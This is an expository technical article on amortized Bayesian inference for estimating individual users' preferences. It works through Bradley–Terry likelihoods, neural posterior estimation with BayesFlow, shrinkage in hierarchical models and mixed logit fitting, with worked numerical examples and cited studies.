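# Amortized inference of individual preferences across millions of users

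## How one person's preferences are inferred from choices

Amortized inference is a statistical technique that trains a neural network once to turn any new set of data into a probability distribution over the hidden quantities behind the data. Researchers in epidemiology, particle physics, neuroscience and cognitive psychology use it, mostly with simulators, which are programs that produce artificial data from chosen settings but whose equations can't be solved to recover the settings from the data. More recently, machine-learning researchers have begun to apply it to the users of AI systems, inferring what a particular person wants from that person's choices or messages. Once the network is trained, each additional person requires only one pass through it, so an assistant with millions of users could in principle hold a separate estimate for each of them.

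The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces the rule with the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle, in a tailwind of unknown strength. The ball lands 13 metres away, and the task is to infer the angle. The prior is the set of probabilities one gives to the possible angles before measuring anything, perhaps based on a record of many people's throws. The likelihood is the probability of a 13-metre throw at a given angle, such as 30 degrees. Multiplying the two for every angle and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities of the angles given the measurement. Here the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land at 13 metres while the angles in between carry the ball too far, so the average of the two peaks is almost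 certainly not the angle that was used.

For a user, the preference corresponds to the angle and the choices to the distance. The prior is the probability we give each possible preference before seeing any of the user's choices. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices if the user had a given preference. The posterior combines the prior and the likelihood.

The choices are usually between two options. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) studies how to tune hearing aids, whose wearers often do not know their own best settings. It relies on the psychological finding that people compare two options more easily than they rate one on a scale. Comparisons are still noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of chatbot answers and later judged some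 of them again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where they had first called one answer slightly better. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and the likelihood has to allow for people sometimes picking the option they like less.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the shared reward model

Most work on AI systems takes its likelihood from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The model gives each answer a number, its reward, and makes the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B a logistic function of the difference:

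P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, since only differences enter, so a reward has no meaning on its own. The logistic curve is a convention. Ignatenko and colleagues assume normally distributed noise instead, which gives a curve of much the same shape. (What happens when people choose in some quite different way is a matter for a later section.)

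A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much a person will probably like the response. Developers collect many comparisons and adjust the network until the chosen responses outscore the rejected ones by margins that fit the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting chatbots to human preferences, developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

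A single reward model for all users can hide opposing preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with user A, who prefers a formal response to a casual one, and user B, who prefers the reverse. When their choices are pooled, each response wins half the time. The only reward difference that fits is zero, so the model is indifferent even though both users have a clear preference. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, with users who want detailed answers and users who want concise ones.

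When the groups are unequal in size, the minority loses. If 80% of votes favour one of two answers, the fitted difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, and a chatbot trained to maximize reward will give the majority's answer to everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a shared reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake in each choice. Their hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority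 slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how many users have tastes opposite to the average, using 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two chatbots. A user with average tastes picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the response without the table. An estimated 46% of users differ from the average preference on emoji, but only 9% do on length, so a shared model does far less harm on length. The estimation treats every vote as if it came from a separate person, so part of the disagreement in all these figures may come from people whose tastes change from one vote to the next.

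### Four choices, worked through

Suppose a user's taste for detail is the reward of a detailed answer minus the reward of a brief one, and it takes one of three values: 2 if the user likes detail, 0 if they are indifferent, and −2 if they like brevity. Before the user makes any choices, each value is equally likely. The user then compares a detailed answer with a brief one four times and picks the detailed one three times.

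The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a detailed pick under each taste. If the four choices are independent given the taste, the likelihood of three detailed picks followed by a brief one is the cube of that probability times the probability of a brief pick.

| Taste for detail | Prior | Chance of picking the detailed answer | Likelihood of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
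| 2 | 1/3 | 0.881 | 0.881³ × 0.119 = 0.0815 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 1/3 | 0.119 | 0.119³ × 0.881 = 0.0015 | 0.01 |

Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, which is 0.1455. The four choices make a preference for brevity very unlikely, but they barely distinguish a preference for detail from no preference.

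The best single guess is 2, and a system that kept only that guess would predict that the user picks the next detailed answer 88% of the time. Averaging the predictions for all three tastes, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives 71%. Without the spread of the posterior, the system is overconfident by 17 points and can't detect that a fifth question would be worth asking. Lee and colleagues criticize methods that store one fixed set of numbers per user for this reason, because they treat a user with a long, consistent record and a user with a few contradictory choices as equally well understood. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the posterior mean is enough if rewards are linear in the tastes and the only task is to pick the best answer now. Here that mean is 1.1, so the system would give the detailed answer either way.

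The prior also affects the estimate considerably when choices are few. Suppose the population leans towards brevity, with prior probabilities of 0.1 for a taste of 2, 0.3 for 0 and 0.6 for −2. The same four choices then give posterior probabilities of about 0.29, 0.67 and 0.03, so the best guess is indifference, a taste of 0.

More data would settle which taste on the list fits best. Thirty detailed picks out of forty would raise the posterior for a taste of 2 to 0.93 under the original equal prior. But someone who picks detail exactly three times in four has a taste of about 1.1, which is not on the list, so the calculation would assign high probability to a somewhat wrong value.

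### Why the sum becomes costly

The example needed three products, but each user in Fradkin and colleagues' model has seventeen parameters: thirteen tastes in style, three tastes in the chatbot's attributes, and a weight on accuracy. Even a crude grid of three possible values for each parameter gives 129 million combinations to score per person.

Fradkin and colleagues find the peak of the posterior and approximate the area around it with a bell curve, repeating the search after every choice. In a simulation with 200 artificial users, ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between serving the average taste and knowing the user's own, and forty comparisons closed 58%. They drew those users from the same model they used for inference, so the likelihood was correct by construction. The approximation also requires a likelihood that can be written down and evaluated quickly.

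Often there is no practical formula for the probability of a user's choices. Poddar and colleagues represent a user by a list of numbers that a neural network learns, with no fixed meaning such as "likes tables". To score a vote without knowing the list, one has to average the probability of that vote over every list the user might have, and that integral has no workable solution. Simulators bring a second difficulty. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies measles in British cities. Its epidemic simulator is easy to run forward, but finding the probability of one city's reported cases would mean adding up the probabilities of every unseen course of infection that could have produced them. A simulator of what a user noticed, remembered and then typed could run into the same problem, because many different hidden histories can end in the same message.

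The standard tool for difficult posteriors is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its simplest form, it is a guided random walk through the possible tastes. At each step, the program proposes a small random change to the current tastes and compares prior times likelihood before and after the change. It moves if the new value is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Over a long walk, the share of time spent near any set of tastes approaches the posterior probability of those tastes. Because the program uses only ratios, it never has to add up the 129 million combinations.

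According to *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which concerns a model of human decisions, MCMC converges to the exact posterior as the chain gets longer, but it needs an explicit likelihood and has to start over for each new dataset. Starting over can take a lot of computation. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Hough and Bloom (2026) infer sixteen properties of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. They estimate that one posterior requires 100,000 to a million likelihood evaluations, and that a typical run for a single pair takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores.

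### Paying once

Amortized inference replaces the separate walks with one round of training. A program repeatedly draws a taste from the prior, and the simulator generates choices that a person with that taste might make. This produces a large set of tastes paired with choices. In the four-choice example, 56% of simulated users who picked the detailed answer three times out of four would have a taste of 2. That proportion is the posterior probability of a taste of 2, found without using the likelihood formula. An inference network trained on the pairs learns these proportions for every pattern of choices at once (the next section describes the training). Given a real person's choices, the network outputs the posterior.

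Inference is called "amortized" when a large initial computation is spread over many later uses. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) credits the idea to Gershman and Goodman in 2014. Hough and Bloom's training took about 300,000 simulations, roughly what MCMC needs for one pair of stars. After that, each further pair took 0.45 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

Models of human choice need much less computation than models of stars, so amortization saves less time. An easier test in *From Mice to Trains* (2026), on a network model with three unknowns, is probably a closer comparison. MCMC took 33 minutes for 500 datasets. The inference network took 38 minutes to train and then under a second for all 500, so the total times were roughly the same. At the same rates, a million datasets would take MCMC about 46 days and the trained network about half an hour. A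 large company could spread those 46 days over many machines, even if it had to repeat the work whenever users made new choices. Amortization is therefore a convenience when the likelihood is a simple formula, but ordinary MCMC can't be used at all when there is only a simulator.

Because one network serves the whole population, its estimate for a particular user can be less accurate than a calculation done for that user alone. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, calls this the amortization gap and narrows it by using the network's estimate as the starting point for a short individual fit. The network also applies only within the range of data that the simulator covered in training. *BayesFlow* (Radev, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) calls this range the scope of amortization.

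Within that scope, the method has already worked on very large numbers of people. In 2022 von Krause, Radev and Voss, in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, used neural networks to estimate how quickly and how cautiously each of 1.2 million people made simple decisions. According to their account of the study, *Mental speed across the life-span*, standard methods would have taken well over a year. Shen and colleagues applied the same procedure to both the measles simulator and survey respondents choosing digital cameras. In the survey, they inferred each person's tastes from the first few of sixteen choices and predicted the last four.

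Both studies had advantages that an AI assistant lacks. Psychologists had spent years validating the decision model used in the first, and the camera survey offered fixed menus with listed features and prices. Shen and colleagues state that their method depends on an accurate simulator. No one has a simulator that accurate for how a person's wishes lead to clicks and messages in open conversation, or a way to check an inferred preference against the user's true one. The following sections examine whether a method proven on scientific simulators also works for people under those conditions.

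## Training a network on simulated people

This kind of training, on simulated pairs of tastes and choices, is called neural posterior estimation. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and a Python library that carries it out.

In the four-choice example, the program might draw a taste of 2 from the prior, and the simulator might then produce the record "detailed, brief, detailed, detailed". The program stores the taste and record together, then repeats the process with a new draw.

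The inference network learns from these pairs and has two parts. A summary network compresses the record of choices into a short list of numbers, and a density estimator turns that list into a probability distribution over tastes. Since the program knows the taste behind every record, it can look up how much probability the network gave to the correct one, and it adjusts both parts to raise that probability. (Some systems train on real people's choices instead, which the next section covers.)

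If the simulator is fast, it can generate new people for every training step, so the network never trains on the same person twice. If it is slow, developers simulate a fixed set of people in advance and reuse them many times. The network can then memorize them, so Kühmichel and colleagues recommend testing it during training on simulated people outside that set.

### Why the loss leads to the posterior

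Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = E[−log q(θ | x)]

Here θ is the preference, x is the person's choices, q(θ | x) is the probability the network gives to θ after processing x, and E is the average over simulated people. If the network gives the true preference a probability of 1, the loss for that person is 0. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

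To find where the loss is lowest, consider only the simulated people who made one particular set of choices x. The share of them with preference θ is the posterior probability p(θ | x), so their average loss is

−Σ p(θ | x) log q(θ | x) = −Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x) + Σ p(θ | x) log[p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)]

where each sum runs over all preferences. The first term on the right depends only on the true posterior, so the network can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's answer is from the true posterior. Because log z is never more than z − 1, this term can't be negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every preference. The same argument applies to every other set of choices, so the whole loss is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior for all of them.

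Among simulated users who picked the detailed answer three times out of four, the true posterior is 0.56 for a taste of 2, 0.43 for 0 and 0.01 for −2. A network that outputs these probabilities has an average loss of 0.73 on this group. A network that has learned nothing and gives each taste a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. An overconfident network that gives 98% to a taste of 2, the most probable taste, and 1% to each of the others has an even higher loss, 2.04, because 43% of these users are indifferent (a taste of 0) and the loss on each of them is 4.6.

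The proof assumes a network flexible enough to represent every posterior, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. According to *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026), perfect convergence is unrealistic, though the remaining errors can become negligible. Theorems guarantee that a good enough network exists, but developers have to find its size and design by experiment. The loss is also averaged only over simulated people. Choices that the simulator never produces add nothing to it, so the proof does not guarantee that the network will respond to them correctly (a later section covers the consequences).

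The choice of divergence matters when the density estimator is too simple to match the posterior. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, point out that the loss used here is high when the network gives little probability to plausible preferences. The network therefore tends to spread its probability widely. Standard variational inference minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction and tends to leave out plausible values. For the thrown ball, with its two plausible angles, a network that can only output a single bell curve would stretch it over both and put the peak between them. Variational inference with the same bell curve would usually cover only one of the angles.

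The trained network also has the prior built in, because the prior determined which simulated people it was trained on. In the four-choice example, replacing the equal prior with one for a population that leans towards brevity lowered the probability of a taste for detail from 0.56 to 0.29. A network trained with the equal prior would still output 0.56 for that population until it was retrained. Kühmichel and colleagues can avoid retraining by giving the network a description of the prior, such as its width, as an extra input and varying it during training.

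Ko and Domke extend this idea to the likelihood. Their network receives the data along with the type and settings of both the prior and the likelihood. They trained a single network on problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations. One likelihood it handles is a yes-or-no choice with the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model. The network always outputs a bell curve. Where that is too crude, they draw samples from the curve and reweight them using the exact prior and likelihood.

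### Compressing a list of choices

If a user's taste is fixed and each choice is independent of the others, the order of the choices carries no information about the taste. A summary network can use this by processing each choice separately and averaging the results:

T = (1/N) × [t(x₁) + t(x₂) + … + t(x_N)]

Here N is the number of choices, each x is one of them, and t is a neural network that turns a choice into a list of numbers. Machine-learning researchers call this design a Deep Set. If every comparison is between a detailed answer and a brief one, t can be 1 for a detailed pick and 0 for a brief one. The average is then the share of detailed picks, and together with N it contains all the record's information about the taste. When the pairs vary, t has to represent the features of both answers as well as the pick.

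A more elaborate design, the set transformer, lets the choices interact before it pools them. Kühmichel and colleagues note that it can capture more complex relations between observations but needs more memory and computation. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a summary with at least two to four times as many numbers as there are unknowns. Fradkin and colleagues' model of chatbot votes has seventeen parameters per user, which would mean a summary of at least 34 to 68 numbers.

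Ignoring the order would be a mistake if a user's tastes drift, or if reading one answer changes what the user wants from the next. The library includes time-series networks that keep the order, but the simulator would then also have to generate realistic drift.

### Turning the summary into a distribution

Suppose the taste for detail can take any value. The simplest density estimator is a bell curve whose mean m and standard deviation s depend on the summary. Apart from a constant, its loss for a person with taste θ is

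(θ − m)² / (2s²) + log s

The first term is large when the network's error is much larger than the spread it predicted. The second term grows with the spread, so vague answers also increase the loss. If the network's root-mean-square error is 0.8, the average loss is lowest at s = 0.8. Training therefore moves the predicted uncertainty towards the size of the network's error on simulated people.

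A normalizing flow can represent more complicated shapes than a bell curve. The bell curve assumes that (θ − m)/s follows a standard normal distribution, and a flow replaces that subtraction and division with a chain of more flexible, reversible steps. *Inference for Log-Gaussian Cox Point Processes using Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the flow turns the unknown parameters into standard normal noise when run forwards, and turns noise into a draw from the posterior when run backwards. During training, the program runs the flow forwards to compute the probability of the true preference, and a term for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space replaces log s. For a real user, the program runs the flow backwards on random noise, perhaps a thousand times, to get a thousand plausible preferences.

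Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start with noise and remove it in many small steps. According to Kühmichel and colleagues, they are more expressive than flows but slower. A common type of flow produces a draw in a single step but may work poorly with many unknowns or several peaks. An assistant that must update its estimate before each reply would probably need a flow, while a system that updates all its users' estimates overnight could use a diffusion model.

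### Users with few choices and users with thousands

A network trained only on records of four choices would be wrong about records of forty. Three detailed picks out of four gave a posterior of 0.56 for a taste of 2, but thirty out of forty gave 0.93, even though the share is the same. The standard fix is to vary the number of choices during training and give that number to the network as an input. This takes a lot of memory when some people have long records, because the memory needed for each training step grows with the length of the longest record.

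Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *It Just Takes Two*, avoid most of that computation. They first train the summary network and the density estimator together on sets of only one or two observations. They then freeze the summary network, run it once over sets of every size they expect, and store the averages. Finally, they retrain only the density estimator on these averages. The average of 5,000 observations is a list of the same length as the average of two, so this last stage takes the same amount of computation however large the sets are.

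A network needs to train on multiple choices from each simulated person, because a hidden influence other than the preference often affects several of a person's choices. Suppose some users habitually pick whichever answer is on the left. If a user picks a detailed answer on the left, the reason could be a taste for detail or the habit. If the same user then picks a brief answer on the left, the habit becomes the better explanation, but a network can learn this only by seeing the two choices together.

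In principle, training on single observations and pairs is enough for sets of any size. Wehenkel and colleagues assume that each observation has an ideal list of numbers, and that the average of these lists, together with the number of observations, contains all the information about the unknown. Training on single observations ensures that the ideal list is some function g of the network's list. Training on pairs ensures that g(y₁) + g(y₂) depends only on y₁ + y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the network's lists for the two observations. If g is continuous, it must then be a linear function plus a constant. Applying such a function to an average gives the same result as averaging its values, so a summary that is right for pairs is also right for a thousand observations.

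The theorem assumes an ideal list, so it holds exactly only for some probability models. For preferences, it holds if all users choose from the same fixed menu of pairs, because counts of picks are then sufficient. It fails for Bradley–Terry choices between answers that are new each time, since no fixed list of averages captures all the information about a taste in such choices. The method may still work there. Wehenkel and colleagues tested it on four tasks that break the assumption, such as estimating the radius of a circle from cluttered images, and accuracy improved steadily as the sets grew to 1,000 observations. Training on full sets of 1,000 took about 100 times as much computation and gave no consistent improvement. Training on sets of up to ten took three to four times as much computation and helped on one of the four tasks. The guarantee doesn't extend to set transformers, and none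 of the experiments involved people.

Wehenkel and colleagues also leave out any connection between the number of observations and the unknown being estimated. Such a connection probably exists for users, since people who dislike an assistant's answers may stop using it after a few tries. A short record is therefore itself a sign of what someone wants. A simulator could also simulate when people leave, but its developer would have to know how leaving depends on preference.

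### The largest application to people

Von Krause and colleagues' study of 1.2 million people used BayesFlow, the predecessor of Kühmichel and colleagues' library. A draft of the paper in von Krause (2021), *Using the diffusion model to study individual differences*, gives the details. The data came from an online test of implicit racial bias that people took between September 2016 and December 2018. They sorted words and pictures into two categories by pressing one of two keys, 60 times under each of two conditions. The researchers used the test only as an example of a simple decision with a right answer, not to study bias.

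Their simulator was the diffusion model of decisions, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 (it is unrelated to the noise-removing networks above). In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence and responds when it reaches one of two thresholds. The drift rate is how fast evidence accumulates, which the researchers interpreted as mental speed. The distance between the thresholds represents caution, because a cautious person waits for more evidence. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the picture and pressing the key. Each person had six parameters: a drift rate and a threshold distance for each condition, and separate non-decision times for correct and incorrect responses. The priors were flat over wide ranges, such as 0.1 to 7 for the drift rates.

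Training the networks on about 50,000 simulations took roughly eight hours on a laptop with a graphics processor. Inference for the entire dataset took about 24 hours on a machine without one.

Average response times got slower from about age 20, as earlier studies had found, but drift rates rose until about age 30, stayed roughly level until 60 and then fell. In young and middle adulthood, responses slowed with age because people were more cautious and needed more time to see and respond. The researchers compared people of different ages at one time, so the curve may partly reflect differences between generations.

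The study inferred these traits from response times and errors, and did not estimate anyone's preferences. The researchers also needed less accuracy about each individual than an assistant would, because their main results are averages for each year of age. These averages often cover thousands or tens of thousands of people, so random errors about individuals largely cancelled out. An assistant acts on each estimate separately, so an error about one user affects that user in full.

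The researchers could also leave people out, whereas a company can't exclude users whose behaviour doesn't suit its model. They kept 1,185,898 of 1,804,325 participants (66%). They dropped those who hadn't finished the test, hadn't given a year of birth, were outside the age range or had responded implausibly fast too often. They also dropped everyone who had made no errors or whose estimated parameters fell outside the range of the prior.

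A later paper, von Krause's *Exploring the Associations of Evidence Accumulation Model Parameters with Socioeconomic Outcomes*, again reports results for parameters of decision speed, using an even larger sample of more than five million people from the same project. *Big Data Analysis of the Associations Between Cognitive Parameters and Socioeconomic Outcomes* relates such parameters to education, income and job prestige. The associations were small, and the strongest predictor was how much a person's mental speed varied from trial to trial.

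### Simulating people who plan

Simulating a choice in the Bradley–Terry model takes only two rewards and a random number. People who plan are harder to simulate, because their behaviour depends on what they believe and how much loss they expect from each action. For example, someone throwing a ball at a target sees the distance only roughly and knows that their throw will be imprecise. A Bayesian model of this person combines what they see with their prior belief about the distance, then picks the throw with the lowest expected loss. A formula gives the best throw in a few cases. In all others, the computer has to search for it, and inferring someone's beliefs and loss function from their behaviour means repeating the search for every candidate combination of the two.

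*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to replace the search. The network takes the person's parameters (their prior belief, perceptual and motor noise, and costs) and what the person perceived on a given trial, and outputs the best action. Its training loss is the simulated person's expected cost, so the researchers don't have to solve any examples beforehand. Training took ten minutes. In cases with an exact solution, the resulting posteriors closely matched it. The researchers also applied the method to data from three experiments on human movement.

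Here the network amortizes the simulated person's decision, but inference still uses MCMC, which took ten seconds for a typical record of 60 trials. At that rate, inference for a million people would take 116 days on one machine. Straub and colleagues didn't try it, but a developer could use the trained actor as the simulator for neural posterior estimation, since it produces an action almost instantly for any set of parameters.

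Their experiments with simulated data also showed that different beliefs and costs can lead to the same behaviour. A person whose throws fall short may think the target is closer than it is, or may dislike the effort of a long throw. A user who keeps choosing brief answers may like brevity, or may expect long answers to be padded. If the assistant's long answers improved, only the user who expected padding would start choosing them. Even with faster computation, inference can separate these explanations only if the data include situations where they predict different choices.

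So far the method covers single actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a throw. But users may plan over several steps, for example by asking a vague question to see what the assistant does and then refining it. A simulator of such a user would have to model what they expect from the assistant at each step.

### How many people repay the training

Amortized inference saves computing time once the number of people exceeds

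training cost / (cost per person by the usual method − cost per person with the network)

In the study of 1.2 million people, training the network took 8 hours (28,800 seconds), and inference took 24 hours, or 0.07 seconds per person in the final sample. *Mental speed across the life-span* estimates that standard methods would have needed more than a year. Even one year would have been 26.6 seconds per person, so the network saved at least 26.5 seconds on each. At that rate, the time saved equals the training time after about 1,090 people. This figure is rough because the timings come from different machines, but the sample was about a thousand times larger.

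How many people the network must be used on before it saves time overall depends heavily on how slow the usual method is. If the usual method took 0.1 seconds per person, the same network would need about a million people to make up for its training time. If it took less than 0.07 seconds, the network would never save time. For simple choice models with a likelihood formula, a company might therefore do better to fit each user directly.

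The formula counts estimates rather than people, and one person may need many. If a system updates its estimate after each of a user's forty choices, 27 such users produce nearly 1,090 estimates. But developers have to train the network again whenever they change the simulator, for instance to cover how users react to new features of the assistant. The formula also leaves out the work of building a simulator and checking that it resembles real people, which for an assistant would probably take far more effort than eight hours of computing.

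### What BayesFlow can do now

Kühmichel and colleagues rewrote BayesFlow for its second version, which works with all the popular deep-learning frameworks and offers a choice of flows, diffusion models and other density estimators. It can also learn the likelihood instead of the posterior. Developers can then change the prior without retraining, but they have to go back to running MCMC for each person. BayesFlow can also train a network to estimate which of several simulators most likely produced a person's data, which could help if users choose by different rules.

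The most useful addition for assistants may be support for pretrained foundation models as summary networks. A language model could turn a user's messages into the list of numbers that the density estimator needs, though the simulator would still have to generate realistic messages for training. The library also includes tools to detect real data that don't resemble the simulations.

The examples so far assume a known prior, but no one knows in advance how tastes vary across an assistant's users. BayesFlow has a component for multilevel models that can estimate a population's distribution together with each member's parameters, but Kühmichel and colleagues still label it experimental.

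## Estimating a population and its members together

A company that launches an assistant doesn't know how much its users' tastes vary, but it can learn this from the same choices that reveal each user's own tastes. A hierarchical model estimates both together. *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice* (Braun and McAuliffe, 2008) describes a version in which each person's choices depend on hidden tastes, which are drawn from a population distribution whose average and spread are unknown. Everyone's choices help to estimate this distribution, which then serves as the prior for each person's tastes.

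Some researchers plug in a single best estimate of the population's average and spread, a shortcut known as empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis also computes a posterior for both, so uncertainty about them makes each person's estimate less certain. With millions of users the two approaches should nearly agree, because so much data leaves little uncertainty about the average and spread.

### The pull towards the average

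Suppose that tastes for detail follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). Each observation of a user is a number equal to the user's taste plus noise with variance 4. (Numbers are used here because yes-or-no choices have no such simple formula.) After n observations, the posterior is a bell curve with

mean = n × (average observation) / (n + 4)

variance = 4 / (n + 4)

If a user's true taste is 3 and their first five observations happen to average exactly 3, the estimate is 1.67, and the 95% interval, 0.36 to 2.97, narrowly excludes the true value. After 50 observations with the same average, the estimate is 2.78, and the interval, 2.24 to 3.31, includes the true value.

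This pull towards the population average is called shrinkage. After five observations, the raw average has an expected squared error of 0.8 for everyone. Shrinkage lowers the error to 0.44 on average across the population, but raises it for the 9% of people whose taste is more than about 1.7 from the mean. For someone with a taste of 3, the expected squared error rises from 0.8 to 2.0. The intervals are also wrong more often for unusual people, even though they are right for 95% of the population (a later section covers this).

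Only one person in 740 has a taste above 3, but that is 1,350 people in a million. An assistant would treat each of them as only mildly unusual until it had seen many of their choices, and many users may never make enough.

The strength of the pull also depends on the assumed shape of the population. Suppose 5% of people belonged to a cluster with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, while the rest followed the original bell curve. A model that included the cluster would estimate about 2.3 from the same five observations. Assuming a single bell curve would pull the cluster's members towards people they don't resemble.

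### The mixed logit model

The standard hierarchical model of choice in economics and marketing is the mixed logit. Each option has attributes, such as a price and a brand, and its value v to a person is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by that person's taste for it. If the person also experiences random noise of a particular form (a Gumbel distribution), the chance of choosing option j out of J is

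P(j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_J))

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The logit is "mixed" because tastes differ between people. Modelers usually assume that tastes follow a bell curve in several dimensions, with an average for each taste and a covariance matrix that contains the spread of each taste and the correlations between tastes. If users who like tables usually like headings too, a user's choice about tables is also evidence about whether that user likes headings.

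MCMC takes a long time to fit this model when there are many people. Braun and McAuliffe simulated 25,000 people who each made 25 choices among twelve items with ten attributes. In a population with varied tastes, variational inference took about an hour. Their machine ran out of memory running MCMC, which they extrapolated would have taken two days. On smaller datasets the two methods were about equally accurate, but Braun and McAuliffe measured accuracy by predicting the choices of an average person, which is easier than recovering each person's tastes.

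### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference looks for the distribution q, within some simple family, that is closest to the posterior. It can't measure the distance directly, since that would require knowing the posterior. Instead it maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For one person with tastes θ and choices x,

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

where E_q is the average over tastes drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is high when q favours tastes that make the person's choices likely. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The name comes from the identity

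log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | x))

The left-hand side is the log of the total probability of the choices, called the "evidence". The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the evidence. The evidence doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO by changing q brings q closer to the posterior. In a hierarchical model, the program adds up the ELBOs of all the people. It adjusts the population's average and spread at the same time, since they determine the prior p(θ).

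The simulation-trained loss from the previous section uses the divergence in the opposite direction, so the two objectives can rank the same mistakes differently. The table gives scores for three possible answers to the four-choice example.

| Probabilities given to tastes of 2, 0 and −2 | ELBO (higher is better) | Simulation-trained loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 (true posterior) | −3.03 | 0.73 |
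| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (know-nothing) | −3.93 | 1.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (overconfident) | −3.54 | 2.04 |

The true posterior is optimal under both the ELBO and the simulation-trained loss. However, the overconfident answer scores better than the uninformative one under the ELBO and worse under the simulation-trained loss.

The difference matters when q is too simple to match the posterior. Suppose long answers usually contain tables. A user's choices then constrain the sum of their tastes for length and for tables more tightly than either taste alone, and the posterior might have a correlation of −0.8 between the two. If q is a bell curve in which the two tastes are independent, maximizing the ELBO gives each taste a standard deviation only 60% as large as it should be. The simulation-trained loss would give each taste the right standard deviation but still miss the correlation. That would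 be the better error for an assistant that has to detect when it is unsure.

The ELBO can be computed on real people's choices, so the network learns from the actual population rather than a simulated one. However, it requires a likelihood that can be written as a formula.

### One network for everyone

Ordinary variational inference keeps a separate q for each person. A bell curve over five tastes takes 20 numbers (five means and fifteen variances and covariances), so 50,000 people require a million. Rodrigues (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian inference of mixed multinomial logit models to very large datasets*, replaces the separately stored numbers with one inference network that takes a person's menus and choices and outputs that person's 20 numbers.

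In each training step, the network takes a batch of people and outputs a bell curve over each person's tastes. The program draws tastes from these curves, uses them to estimate the ELBO, and adjusts the network and the population's parameters together to raise it. The program writes each draw as the curve's mean plus its spread times random noise, so that it can calculate how a small change to the network would change the estimate.

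Rodrigues tested the method on simulated people with five tastes, who chose among five options. Each person made ten choices, except in the smallest test, where they made five.

| People | MCMC | Separate bell curves | Inference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 2,000 | 21 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 82 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
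| 50,000 | out of memory | 58 minutes | 11 minutes |

With 5,000 people, the typical (root-mean-square) error in an individual's tastes was 0.656 for MCMC and 0.661 for the network. Nearly all of the network's error therefore came from having only ten choices per person rather than from the approximation. With 50,000 people, the network's error was 0.669, but the error of the separate bell curves had risen to 0.994. The program updates a person's curve only when that person is in the batch, whereas every batch improves the network for everyone.

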